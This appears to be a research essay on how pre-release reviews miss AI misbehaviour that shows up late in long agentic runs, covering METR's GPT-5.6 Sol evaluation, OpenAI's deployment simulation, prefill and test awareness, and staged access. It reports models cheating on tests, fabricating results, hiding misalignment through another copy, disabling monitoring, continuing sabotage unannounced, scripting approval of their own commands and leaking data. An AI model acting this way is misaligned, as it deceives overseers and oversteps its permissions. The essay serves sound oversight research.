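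Reviewers would save some time by reading the early part of a trajectory while the run continues and telling the developer about a failure on the day it happens. The developer can then start a repair before the round ends. But the repaired model still needs new full-length runs, unless the reviewers can reproduce the failure in less time.

### Money, people and late changes

Governments and large AI companies could afford the computing for a review of this size. The estimate of $180,000 for 10,000 agent-hours is rough because it is based on one run of one model. A more expensive model might cost several times as much, but that would still be affordable for them.

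Reading the results is harder. Choi's 25-hour run used about half a million tokens an hour, and at that rate 10,000 agent-hours would produce 5 billion tokens. Even if most of this is the same text counted repeatedly, no team could read it in a month, so *d* depends mainly on how well software picks out suspicious passages.

Such software also raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of 1,000 runs and the true rate of misbehaviour is 0.1%, people will have to examine about ten false alarms to find one real case, which is manageable. But a long run contains many more actions that might look suspicious, and a person may need to know what the agent did two days earlier to rule one out.

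A developer may also change the model during the review. If a new version arrives on day 20 of 30, no run on it can last longer than 10 days. With the same 10,000 agent-hours and *k* = 3, the chance of detection falls to about 44%, even if the runs use all 10 days and leave no time for analysis. Runs on the older version are useful only to the extent that the two versions behave alike. Reviewers could ask developers to list what they changed, but a small adjustment to training can alter a tendency that nobody meant to change.

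The US framework's preference for models close to release reduces this risk, and OpenAI did give METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

Even if reviewers have the final model and enough computers, they may lack tests that can measure it. METR had this problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

OpenAI gave METR access to the model over the internet, along with a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI supplied instructions for setting up its own scaffold and answered a questionnaire about risk.

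METR tested the model on the software tasks in its Time Horizon 1.1 suite and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (human working time) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
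| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the suite can measure reliably |

The cheating affected some of the most informative tasks. When METR left out the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval became so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time human work.

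Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who has no use for a cheated task. But it may understate what the model can do, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model for finding a loophole rather than for the skill the task was meant to measure. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating avoids both errors only if the model was no more likely to cheat on tasks it couldn't solve, and Thaman's results suggest that models cheat more on hard tasks.

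METR had no robust figure, so it judged the risk from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. Reviewers with fixed deadlines may often have to rely on similar evidence, which makes their conclusions depend partly on the developer's own tests.

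METR focused on capability because it considered this the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control with current models, but it also learned something about Sol's propensities. Sol cheated openly and concealed misbehaviour, and the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment.

METR found this partly reassuring because, if OpenAI could detect these tendencies and was willing to report them, it would probably also detect worse ones, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. This argument is reasonable if a model always misbehaves clumsily, but weaker if it sometimes misbehaves carefully, because the record would then contain only the obvious cases.

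METR also worried that if a later model showed fewer bad tendencies, it might be better behaved or training might have taught it to avoid detection. METR thought that a traditional pre-release evaluation could not settle which, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. In the formula, reviewers would not know *d*. If they noticed only 1% of cases, the chance of detection in the 20 long runs would fall from 92% to about 2%, and a longer window would barely help.

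METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR understood that OpenAI was checking for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

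### The shortage of long tasks

Cheating distorted the measurement so much partly because METR had few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, out of 228. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before*.

Five tasks are too few for a precise estimate. If a model solved three of them, its true success rate on tasks of that length could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. If it cheated on two tasks, only three valid results would remain.

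The shortage was already apparent in February, when METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called for longer tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), describes how quickly models outgrew the suite. In January, she had predicted that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She adds that METR more often had to guess how long its longest tasks would take humans.

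Those guesses affect the estimated time horizons. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis on the web forum LessWrong, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people's times moved the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%. The rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10%. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast models improve than of a particular model's exact time horizon, which is what a pre-release review needs.

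The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks hardly became harder for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. There are few data on tasks that take people weeks, so a reviewer can't assume that the relationship stays regular at that length.

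METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the newer measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

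At that pace, a suite whose longest tasks are four times the best model's time horizon will be out of date in about seven months. Evaluators have to build and time the tasks before a review starts, because timing a person on a month-long task would use up the whole window.

Open-ended tasks also need human graders. In one of METR's new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's employees scored the designs and judged none useful. Software can grade a program in seconds, but an expert may need hours to judge a research plan, and may find shortcuts harder to recognise in a plan than in a program.

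The new tasks would take a person a long time, but they don't necessarily require long runs from an agent. At the speed of Opus 4.7 on gotree, an agent would finish a 40-hour week of human work in less than seven hours, and perhaps in less than one. A reviewer could run METR's week-long tasks on the first day of a 30-day window and still have no evidence about what the model does on its third day of continuous work.

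## Can simulated or replayed runs take the place of long ones?

A reviewer can test how a model behaves late in a long run without waiting for it to get there. The simplest way is to give the model the record of a run that has already lasted for days and let it continue. This works well if misbehaviour depends on the situation in the record, and less well if it depends on what the model being tested would have done in the earlier days.

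### Starting in the middle

To restart a run partway through, a reviewer needs everything the agent would have at that point: the text in its context window, its saved notes, and the files and machines it was working on. The new model reads the earlier steps as if it had taken them itself, then chooses the next one.

This can save a lot of time. For the invented behaviour in the earlier calculations whose risk grows with the square of elapsed time, twenty runs of 500 hours would produce two or three cases in about 21 days. If reviewers instead used the same 10,000 agent-hours for one-hour continuations of runs that had already reached hour 500, they could expect seven or eight cases and, with enough computers, would finish in an hour.

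Continuations started at different hours could also distinguish a rising risk from a constant one. Suppose half started at hour 10 and half at hour 500, and four cases of the behaviour appeared, all from the late starts. If the risk were constant, all four would come from the late starts only 1 time in 16.

This requires many different 500-hour records, because 10,000 continuations of the same 20 records would test only 20 histories. But the records can come from older models, so reviewers can collect them before the review window opens.

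### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

OpenAI uses a version of this method before its releases, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers take a random sample of real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next response. Other models then search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds. After release, the researchers check their forecasts by applying the same counting procedure to real conversations.

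They tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about a tool's results. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the method after the model's release. For earlier models, they made the forecasts in retrospect.

The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were usually close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. When the real rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least half between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7.

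Simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model would have worked about as well overall as the simulation did for GPT-5.4, and would have been closer for 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation was mainly useful where something had changed, which is also where a reviewer most needs a forecast.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2. The same behaviour is also the best evidence that the method can discover something new, because simulating GPT-5.1 would have revealed it before the model's release.

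OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It also simulates only one response per conversation. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several responses in a row and found no meaningful improvement, but their experiment was preliminary and is weak evidence about behaviour that takes days to develop.

### Simulating the tools

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions change their environment. If the new model decides to delete a file, the reviewer then has to show it an environment without that file. Letting it act on live systems instead could cause the harm the review is meant to prevent.

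Williams and colleagues therefore had another model invent the results of the agent's actions. They tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with a coding agent. To make the results realistic, they gave the simulating model the rest of the original record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to some network services.

They measured realism with a discriminator, a model given two endings to the same session and tasked with picking the real one. At first it picked the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. With all the extra information, this rose to 49.5%, where 50% would be chance.

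OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a figure of 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The discriminator this time was Sol itself, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The simulation predicted that Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. OpenAI saw a rise of similar size when its employees used the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the simulated rate at about 1 in 400 tasks.

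OpenAI attributes part of the rise to greater persistence, which its older tests had missed in the paused long-running model. This is encouraging because it suggests that a simulation can detect at least some persistence without a run of many days.

But the discriminator judged only the last part of each session, and small mistakes add up over a long run. If each simulated result had a 0.1% chance of containing an obvious error, an agent that saw 1,000 results would meet at least one error about 63% of the time. The simulating model's results also have to stay consistent, so that anything the agent deleted on the second day is still gone on the ninth. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) lists such long-term coherence among the basic requirements for a simulated world, and reports that even leading models have substantial gaps as simulators.

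### Histories the new model would not have written

The main objection to all these methods is that the new model might never have reached the recorded situation, and might have reached others that no record contains. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) makes this argument formally for audits of fixed responses, which measure something other than the risk in use if the responses don't come from the model's own distribution.

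Replaying an old model's runs measures how often the new model misbehaves, on average, after the histories the old model produced. The risk that matters is the average over the histories the new model would produce itself. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the new model's long runs reaches a situation where it misbehaves half the time, and that the old model never reaches that situation. The real risk from that situation is 0.5% per run, but the replay would give an estimate of zero.

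OpenAI's paused model shows how this could happen. Earlier models gave up when the sandbox blocked them, so their records end there. A reviewer could start the new model just before the block and watch it keep trying. But no old record could show what it does after it finds a way out.

The error may be small, at least in chat. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's responses in conversations begun by GPT-5.2 with its responses in conversations it had begun itself. If everything else had been simulated perfectly, the difference between the histories would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5. But users write much of a ChatGPT conversation, and those parts don't depend on the model in the same way. An agent that works alone for a hundred hours writes nearly all of its own history, so the error could be much larger. The researchers also warn against assuming that the method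 would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

Another reply is to use records from a model closer to the final one. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI mixed records from GPT-5.5 with records from a nearly finished version of Sol, which presumably behaved much more like the released model. A developer can do this easily because its staff use new models before release. Outside reviewers would have to ask for the records.

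The objection also matters less when a replay reveals harmful behaviour than when it reveals none, because a clean result is much harder to interpret. If a model deletes a customer's data after a plausible history, the developer has a problem to fix even if that history is uncommon.

Replays can also make a model look worse than it is. In the investment experiment by Menon and colleagues, several models that otherwise kept to their goal strayed from it after inheriting a weaker model's record. A reviewer who used only old records might blame the new model for habits it would never have formed on its own.

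### Can a model tell that the history isn't its own?

When reviewers insert or edit a model's earlier output, the result is called a prefill. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice prefills. In one experiment, they gave models records in which the earlier turns attributed to the model contained serious misconduct, let the models continue, and then asked them whether they had written those turns. Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing them in 88% of the records.

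That figure probably overstates its skill. The researchers had no real records of Opus 4.5 behaving so badly, so they couldn't check how often it would disown its own misconduct. Instead, they ran a milder test with questions such as whether the model preferred indie games or blockbusters. When they inserted an answer that contradicted its usual preference, Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on the method, and never disowned an answer it had actually given.

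When the researchers asked models to continue an altered conversation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on the change, and they did so rarely. But a model can return to its usual behaviour without mentioning the inserted text. In two of the three methods, Opus 4.5 did this more often than it identified the insertion. A reviewer who looked only for explicit complaints would miss this, and might conclude that the model resists bad habits when it actually resists only other models' habits.

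Some clues are easy to remove. The testing software had added hidden formatting tags to certain records, and Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that the records were not its own. Imitating the model's style also made detection harder. Reviewers could therefore measure how often a model identifies their records as not its own, and improve the records before relying on the results.

### Skipping the quiet days

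Some long runs consist mostly of waiting. An agent that watches a mailbox for 30 days may work for ten minutes a day, or five hours in total. A reviewer who simulates the calendar and skips the quiet periods can run the whole month in an afternoon.

Several research groups have built such clocks. *ReLiveGym* (2026) tests agents on weeks of replayed real events. The agent can call a "sleep" tool, which jumps the simulation to a time the agent chooses. *SCLATE* (2026) uses a clock that runs at normal speed while the agent or one of its tools is busy and skips ahead when nothing is happening. This avoids a problem with cruder simulators, which may move time forward while an agent is still waiting for a program to finish.

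None of this helps with an agent that works without a break. *EMIP* (2026), a platform that places agents in the video game Minecraft, lets researchers speed up the game, but the models still need time to produce each response. If such an agent runs for 20 days, reviewers can shorten the test only by using a faster model or starting partway through the run.

Simulated days can also be a misleading measure of a run's length. *CEO-Bench* (2026) puts an agent in charge of a simulated company for 500 days. When the same model was run in a different scaffold, the agent took far fewer turns per simulated day. Two agents can therefore complete 500 days with very different amounts of work, and the less active one may never fill its context window. Reviewers should report the number of actions and tokens along with the simulated dates.

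Companies already use quick simulations to screen products. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that the bank Nubank can run 100 simulated conversations with a customer-service agent in under ten minutes, and that these have caught faulty tool calls before they reached customers. But the tools that change records return made-up answers, so the tests can't show what happens when the effects of one action persist and influence later ones, which is how many failures in long runs arise.

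### Rebuilding known failures

Reviewers can also recreate the situation that set off an earlier failure, as Anthropic did after its models attacked real organisations. OpenAI similarly replayed its own incidents to test new safeguards.

OpenAI reports, without giving figures, that when a model improved on tests built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in use. This suggests the tests measured more than the model's memory of particular cases. OpenAI also recommends that tests match the length of real runs, so it evidently doesn't regard short reconstructions as a full substitute for long ones.

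Reviewers can share tests that begin with a failure's trigger and repeat them on every new model within hours. These tests are less useful for estimating how often the failure will occur, because they don't measure how often customers will encounter the trigger.

### Do simulated runs look like tests?

A model that recognises a simulation may behave differently in it. When Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 a mixture of transcripts, it classified nearly all the conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The low rate for simulated conversations is not very surprising, because they were real up to the last response. A week-long simulation with thousands of invented tool results would be harder to make convincing.

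Giving a model a recorded history can also make it suspect that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute placed GPT-5.6 Sol in situations where an AI agent had already begun to sabotage safety research. According to OpenAI, Sol showed awareness of being tested in 9% of these runs, compared with 3.2% when it started afresh. It actively continued the sabotage about 1% of the time, usually without telling the user. The higher rate of test awareness might be due to the replay itself or to the strange behaviour in it.

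There is little evidence on whether longer runs make models more likely to suspect a test. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), signs of awareness grew over a continuous session, but the researchers gave each item only once to each character the model played. *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control simulated robots, found the opposite. Models suspected a test in 19% of single-response episodes and 6% of episodes in which they kept acting and observing the results. Most of the suspicious episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

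It is also unclear whether suspicion makes agents act more or less safely. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. In *CheatBench* (2026), by contrast, agents cheated in 74.6% of the episodes where they voiced suspicion and 62.3% of the rest. But *CheatBench* counts an agent as suspicious if it thinks someone planted a shortcut as bait. An agent has to find the shortcut before it can suspect this, and finding it also gives the agent more opportunity to cheat.

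A model can be reckless when it believes it is in a simulation. Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) point out in *Trilemma* that agents in the UK institute's hacking tests repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that they were dealing with real people. A simulation could therefore make a model look more dangerous than it would be in use.

### Apollo Research and GPT-5.6 Sol

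Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and hidden agendas, examined Sol before release. OpenAI reports that Sol said it was undergoing an alignment test in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models.

The lower figure could mean that Sol recognised fewer tests, or that it recognised them but wrote about it less. Other evidence makes the first explanation hard to accept by itself. METR saw Sol reason a good deal about its test environment, and OpenAI found that Sol did slightly more "metagaming" (reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored) than GPT-5.5. Metagaming is a broader category than awareness of alignment tests, so OpenAI's finding doesn't contradict the lower figure.

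A model can also stop mentioning tests. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), an experimental model whose behaviour depended on oversight said it was being tested in 0% to 1% of episodes on an outside benchmark, compared with 6% to 23% for the untrained model and a control.

When Sol did think about the test, it often guessed the purpose wrong. In one of Apollo's assessments of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), Sol was completely mistaken in about 70% of samples. Such mistakes may limit its ability to fake the right behaviour, but they also make the results harder to interpret, because a model preparing for the wrong test isn't behaving as it normally would.

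Evaluation awareness varies a lot between developers' models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Meta's Muse Spark, assessed in May 2026, had the highest rate Apollo had seen up to then. Reviewers would have to measure awareness again for each new model and each new simulation.

### Looking inside the model

If researchers could read a model's tendencies from its internal activity, they might not need long runs. There seems to be no published evidence yet that this works for behaviour late in a run. OpenAI uses software that monitors Sol's internal activity while Sol writes and can stop an unsafe answer, but it checks the current response for sensitive subjects and does not predict what the model will do three days into a run.

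Apollo Research has studied a related question, which is whether models are becoming aligned or just better at doing what they believe their grader rewards. In July 2026 it reported that the training that developers use for their released models increases this reward-seeking. A measure of reward-seeking might help predict which models will cheat when a long task becomes difficult, but someone would first have to compare it with what the same models do in real long runs.

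### What each shortcut can reach

| Shortcut | Small, constant chance | Chance that rises during a run | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating the next response in real conversations | Yes, down to about 1 in 200,000 messages | Only with starting points from early and late in long runs | Only if some records are past the threshold |
| Continuing a recorded long run | Yes, but fresh short runs do as well | Yes, if the rise depends on a history like the recorded one | Yes, if the record reaches the threshold |
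| Skipping idle time | Yes, if the risk comes from the agent's work | Little help if the agent works without a break | Yes, for events that arrive late |
| Rebuilding known failures | Can show that it exists, not how often it occurs | Poorly | Yes, for known triggers |
| Examining internal activity | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven |

Behaviour is hardest to reach when it becomes more likely because of what the new model itself has done over several days. Reviewers can still save some time by recording their own long runs and continuing from them. With a 14-day window, they could start 20 runs on the first day, let them reach hour 288, and spend the rest of a 10,000-hour budget on one-hour continuations. For the invented behaviour with steeply rising risk, this would give about a 78% chance of seeing at least one case, compared with 57% from 35 ordinary runs of 288 hours. The calculation treats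 the continuations as independent, so the real gain would be smaller if only a few of the 20 histories led to the behaviour.

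## What does staged access add to a review?

Staged access lets a developer learn how a model behaves in real work before everyone can use it. The developer's own staff use the model first, then selected partners, then the public. Before each step, someone decides whether to widen access. If a serious fault appears later, the developer can limit access to a smaller group again or withdraw the model.

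Use by employees produces far more running time than a review. If 1,000 employees each kept an agent busy for five hours a day, they would accumulate 210,000 agent-hours in six weeks, 21 times the 10,000-hour budget in the earlier calculations. If a misbehaviour that was equally likely in every hour never appeared in that time, its rate would probably be below 1 in 70,000 hours. Employees would also give the model tasks that no tester had thought of.

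But five-hour days may contain no run longer than five hours. Staged access supplies long runs only if people choose to start them.

A developer can withdraw a model most easily when it runs on the developer's own servers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and suspended it for all users after a government directive on June 12. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Amazon had reportedly found a way past the safeguards that stop the model from searching for software weaknesses. Anthropic restored the model on July 1 with better detection of such attempts. Withdrawing a model stops its runs but can't undo what its agents have already published or deleted.

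### Six weeks of use at Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview provides the best comparison between a short review and a stage of real use. The model showed such unusual ability during training that Anthropic, for the first time, kept it out of its staff's coding tools until it had completed a 24-hour review.

The reviewers ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They used software to probe the model in invented scenarios, sometimes while suppressing its internal signs of recognising a test. They also replayed a week of real prompts from Anthropic's coding agents, and security specialists tested whether the model would steal its own weights, the files that make up the trained model. The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and staff began using the model on February 24. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after that date, while the model's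 use was being monitored.

Anthropic concluded that the review had not tested the model hard enough in long agentic runs, which were its main concern. The auditing software had trouble faking very long transcripts, and the worst behaviours were too rare to show up without many such transcripts. Reviewers had only 24 hours, which encouraged them to concentrate on blatant failures. Because only a few people had access, the model was also used for fewer kinds of work than it later was across the company.

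During internal use, the model tried to get around a restriction in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses. An earlier version once started a second agent and wrote a script that simulated a keypress to approve the agent's commands. In fewer than 1 in 500,000 responses, the model shared confidential information with staff through web pages that outsiders could open. Anthropic saw no malicious intent in this and added safeguards.

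At a rate of 1 in 500,000, a tester needs about 1.5 million responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. An outside reviewer could get that many from 1,000 runs of 1,500 actions each. The model tried to get around restrictions most often when it lacked permissions that its task required, or when an outage or a bug stopped its work. The variety of such obstacles is harder to reproduce than the number of responses, because a tester has to think of each obstacle before building it.

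Anthropic counted these incidents per response and doesn't report how far into a run they occurred. The obstacles it describes could arise in the first ten minutes. Its experience is therefore strong evidence that real use reveals rare behaviour, but weak evidence that it reveals behaviour that appears only in long runs.

The stage also gave Anthropic time to improve the model before it announced the partner release on April 7. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. Reckless and deceptive behaviour was rarer in the final version but had not disappeared.

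### Thirteen days with GPT-5.6

OpenAI added a partner stage to its release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman told staff on June 24, 2026, that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Two White House offices made the request, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. An unnamed source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

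The preview began on June 26 with a small group of partners. OpenAI widened it worldwide on July 7 and opened the models to the public on July 9, after the Commerce Department signed off in coordination with the White House, according to Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6*. The preview lasted 13 days, and Altman had told staff beforehand that he hoped to release the model after a "couple of weeks". OpenAI therefore had a target date before the partners produced any evidence.

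OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it wanted to learn whether its safeguards against misuse also hindered legitimate work. Outside specialists would keep trying to defeat the safeguards, and feedback would help OpenAI reduce unnecessary refusals and delays. OpenAI did not list long unattended runs among the things to test. Nextgov could not establish whether OpenAI had changed the models before the launch (*OpenAI's advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released*, 2026).

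The main warning about Sol's behaviour as an agent was already public when the preview started. METR published its findings on cheating the same day, and OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, as R&D World reported. This evidence came from earlier tests and OpenAI's internal monitoring. The partner stage seems to have added little evidence about long runs, although OpenAI may have learned things it didn't publish.

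The staged preview also left little time for long runs. A partner who got access on the first day had at most 13 days to complete a run before the public launch, and one who joined when the preview widened had two days.

### Mythos and its partners

Anthropic has restricted its Mythos models for much longer. It released Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that maintain important software. The launch partners, which included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, used the model for defensive security work. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more, bringing the total to around 200, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

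Nine weeks after the April announcement, the public got Fable 5, which has safeguards that the partners' version lacks. Mythos itself stayed restricted. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a later version, Mythos 5.1, again went only to a small set of vetted organisations.

9to5Mac (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards against cyber misuse before it would release models of this class generally. This is a better condition than a date because the company can't meet it just by waiting. But it concerns misuse by people, so a model could meet it and still misbehave when running autonomously.

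A small pilot with outside partners before the April announcement produced no reports of serious alignment incidents. This is only mildly reassuring, because the partners may have had a better version than the one Anthropic's staff used first, and they did less work with it. Anthropic also used software to check records of its own staff's use, while the pilot's result may have depended on what partners noticed and chose to report.

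Anthropic's terms limited the partners to cybersecurity. A partner might leave an agent searching through code for days, but would have no reason to put it in charge of a mailbox for a month. Partner use can miss a lot even within cybersecurity. In late July, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during the UK institute's tests, although partners had been using it since June, with an interruption. The tests gave the model internet access with filters disabled, and the partners may never have used it under those conditions.

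### Harm during internal use

A model can do damage when only its developer's staff have access to it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test, and OpenAI paused its long-running model only after its staff had begun using it. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. A review that begins just before partners receive a model comes too late to prevent such harm.

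Anthropic now gives some outside evaluators earlier access, and its chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the law should require AI companies to give independent evaluators roughly the access employees have. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company already has evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Such access could help more with long runs than a few extra days of review, because evaluators inside the company can study the records of staff use as they accumulate. They may also be able to check whether a model is learning to evade monitoring, which METR considered impossible in a traditional pre-release evaluation.

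Amodei also wants companies to assess the risks each time they deploy a new frontier model internally, and wants the government to be able to block that deployment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports both ideas but expects disputes over judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is still poor.

Limiting access to a few users reduces the evidence, since ten users will give a model less varied work than a thousand. A developer could instead allow many users and restrict what their agents may do. The restrictions would also provide evidence, because in rare cases Mythos Preview tried to get around limits that were too tight for its task.

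### Fourteen days before capabilities research

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He described this as an experiment and a small step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors without human involvement. He suggested that a legal waiting period might start at 60 to 90 days.

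Anthropic could use the 14-day wait for testing, because its staff may still give the model other work. A run that started on the first day could last 336 hours. But the commitment sets only the length of the wait and requires no tests. If staff gave the model only short tasks, Anthropic would learn nothing new about long runs.

Most of the debate has been about how much the wait would slow AI progress. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept up a 14-day wait as AI took over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström counts 84 days gained over six generations of models and considers the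 offer hopelessly inadequate (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026).

If the previous model is nearly as useful for research, a company gives up little by studying the new one for 60 days before using it. A longer wait therefore looks better as a way to make time for testing.

### What a stage needs

A stage with a fixed end date can finish before its long runs do. If a partner stage lasts 14 days and partners start 200-hour runs at an even rate throughout, only the runs that begin in the first five or six days can finish before it ends. About 60% will still be under way when the public gets the model.

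The developer can avoid this by requiring a number of completed runs. To conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of 200-hour runs include a serious unauthorised action, it needs about 300 runs without one. Fifty partners could each supply six runs, all on different tasks. The 60,000 agent-hours would cost about $1.1 million at the price of the gotree run. If all the runs started together, they would finish within nine days.

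The count also has to include runs that people stopped early. Users tend to interrupt agents that are going wrong, so runs that reach hour 200 will look better than the rest. A useful log records who stopped each run, when and why, along with the trajectory, the scaffold and the agent's permissions.

Partners may not want to share such logs, especially when the logs describe software weaknesses that nobody has fixed. Partners could check the logs with software on their own computers and send the developer only the suspicious passages. OpenAI is working with business customers on detection methods that protect privacy.

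The developer should set the pass mark before the first run. Suppose the test requires 300 runs without a failure, but one run fails. Under pressure to launch, the developer adds 174 runs, finds no more failures, and argues that one failure in 474 runs also supports a failure rate of at most 1%. That would be true if the developer had planned 474 runs from the start. But a model that fails in 1% of runs would pass the original test about 5% of the time, and this second chance raises that to about 7.5%. Further extensions would raise it more.

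Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed criteria of this kind for AI development as a whole. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), companies would set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first phase of training. They would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

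Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later phase that rewards a model for good results. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how persistent they are or how readily they cheat. Pretraining loss might help a company decide which models need a demanding stage, but the company needs records of actual runs to decide when that stage can end.

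Someone also needs the authority to refuse the next step. For GPT-5.6, two White House offices made the request. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to approve the model, and his department gave its approval. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for a more predictable process.

| Stage | Length | Minimum number of long runs | Who decides | Condition for moving on |
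|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, before wide staff use | 24 hours | None stated | Anthropic's research leadership | A favourable recommendation after about a dozen checks |
| Mythos models, selected partners | Open-ended | None stated | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards against cyber misuse |
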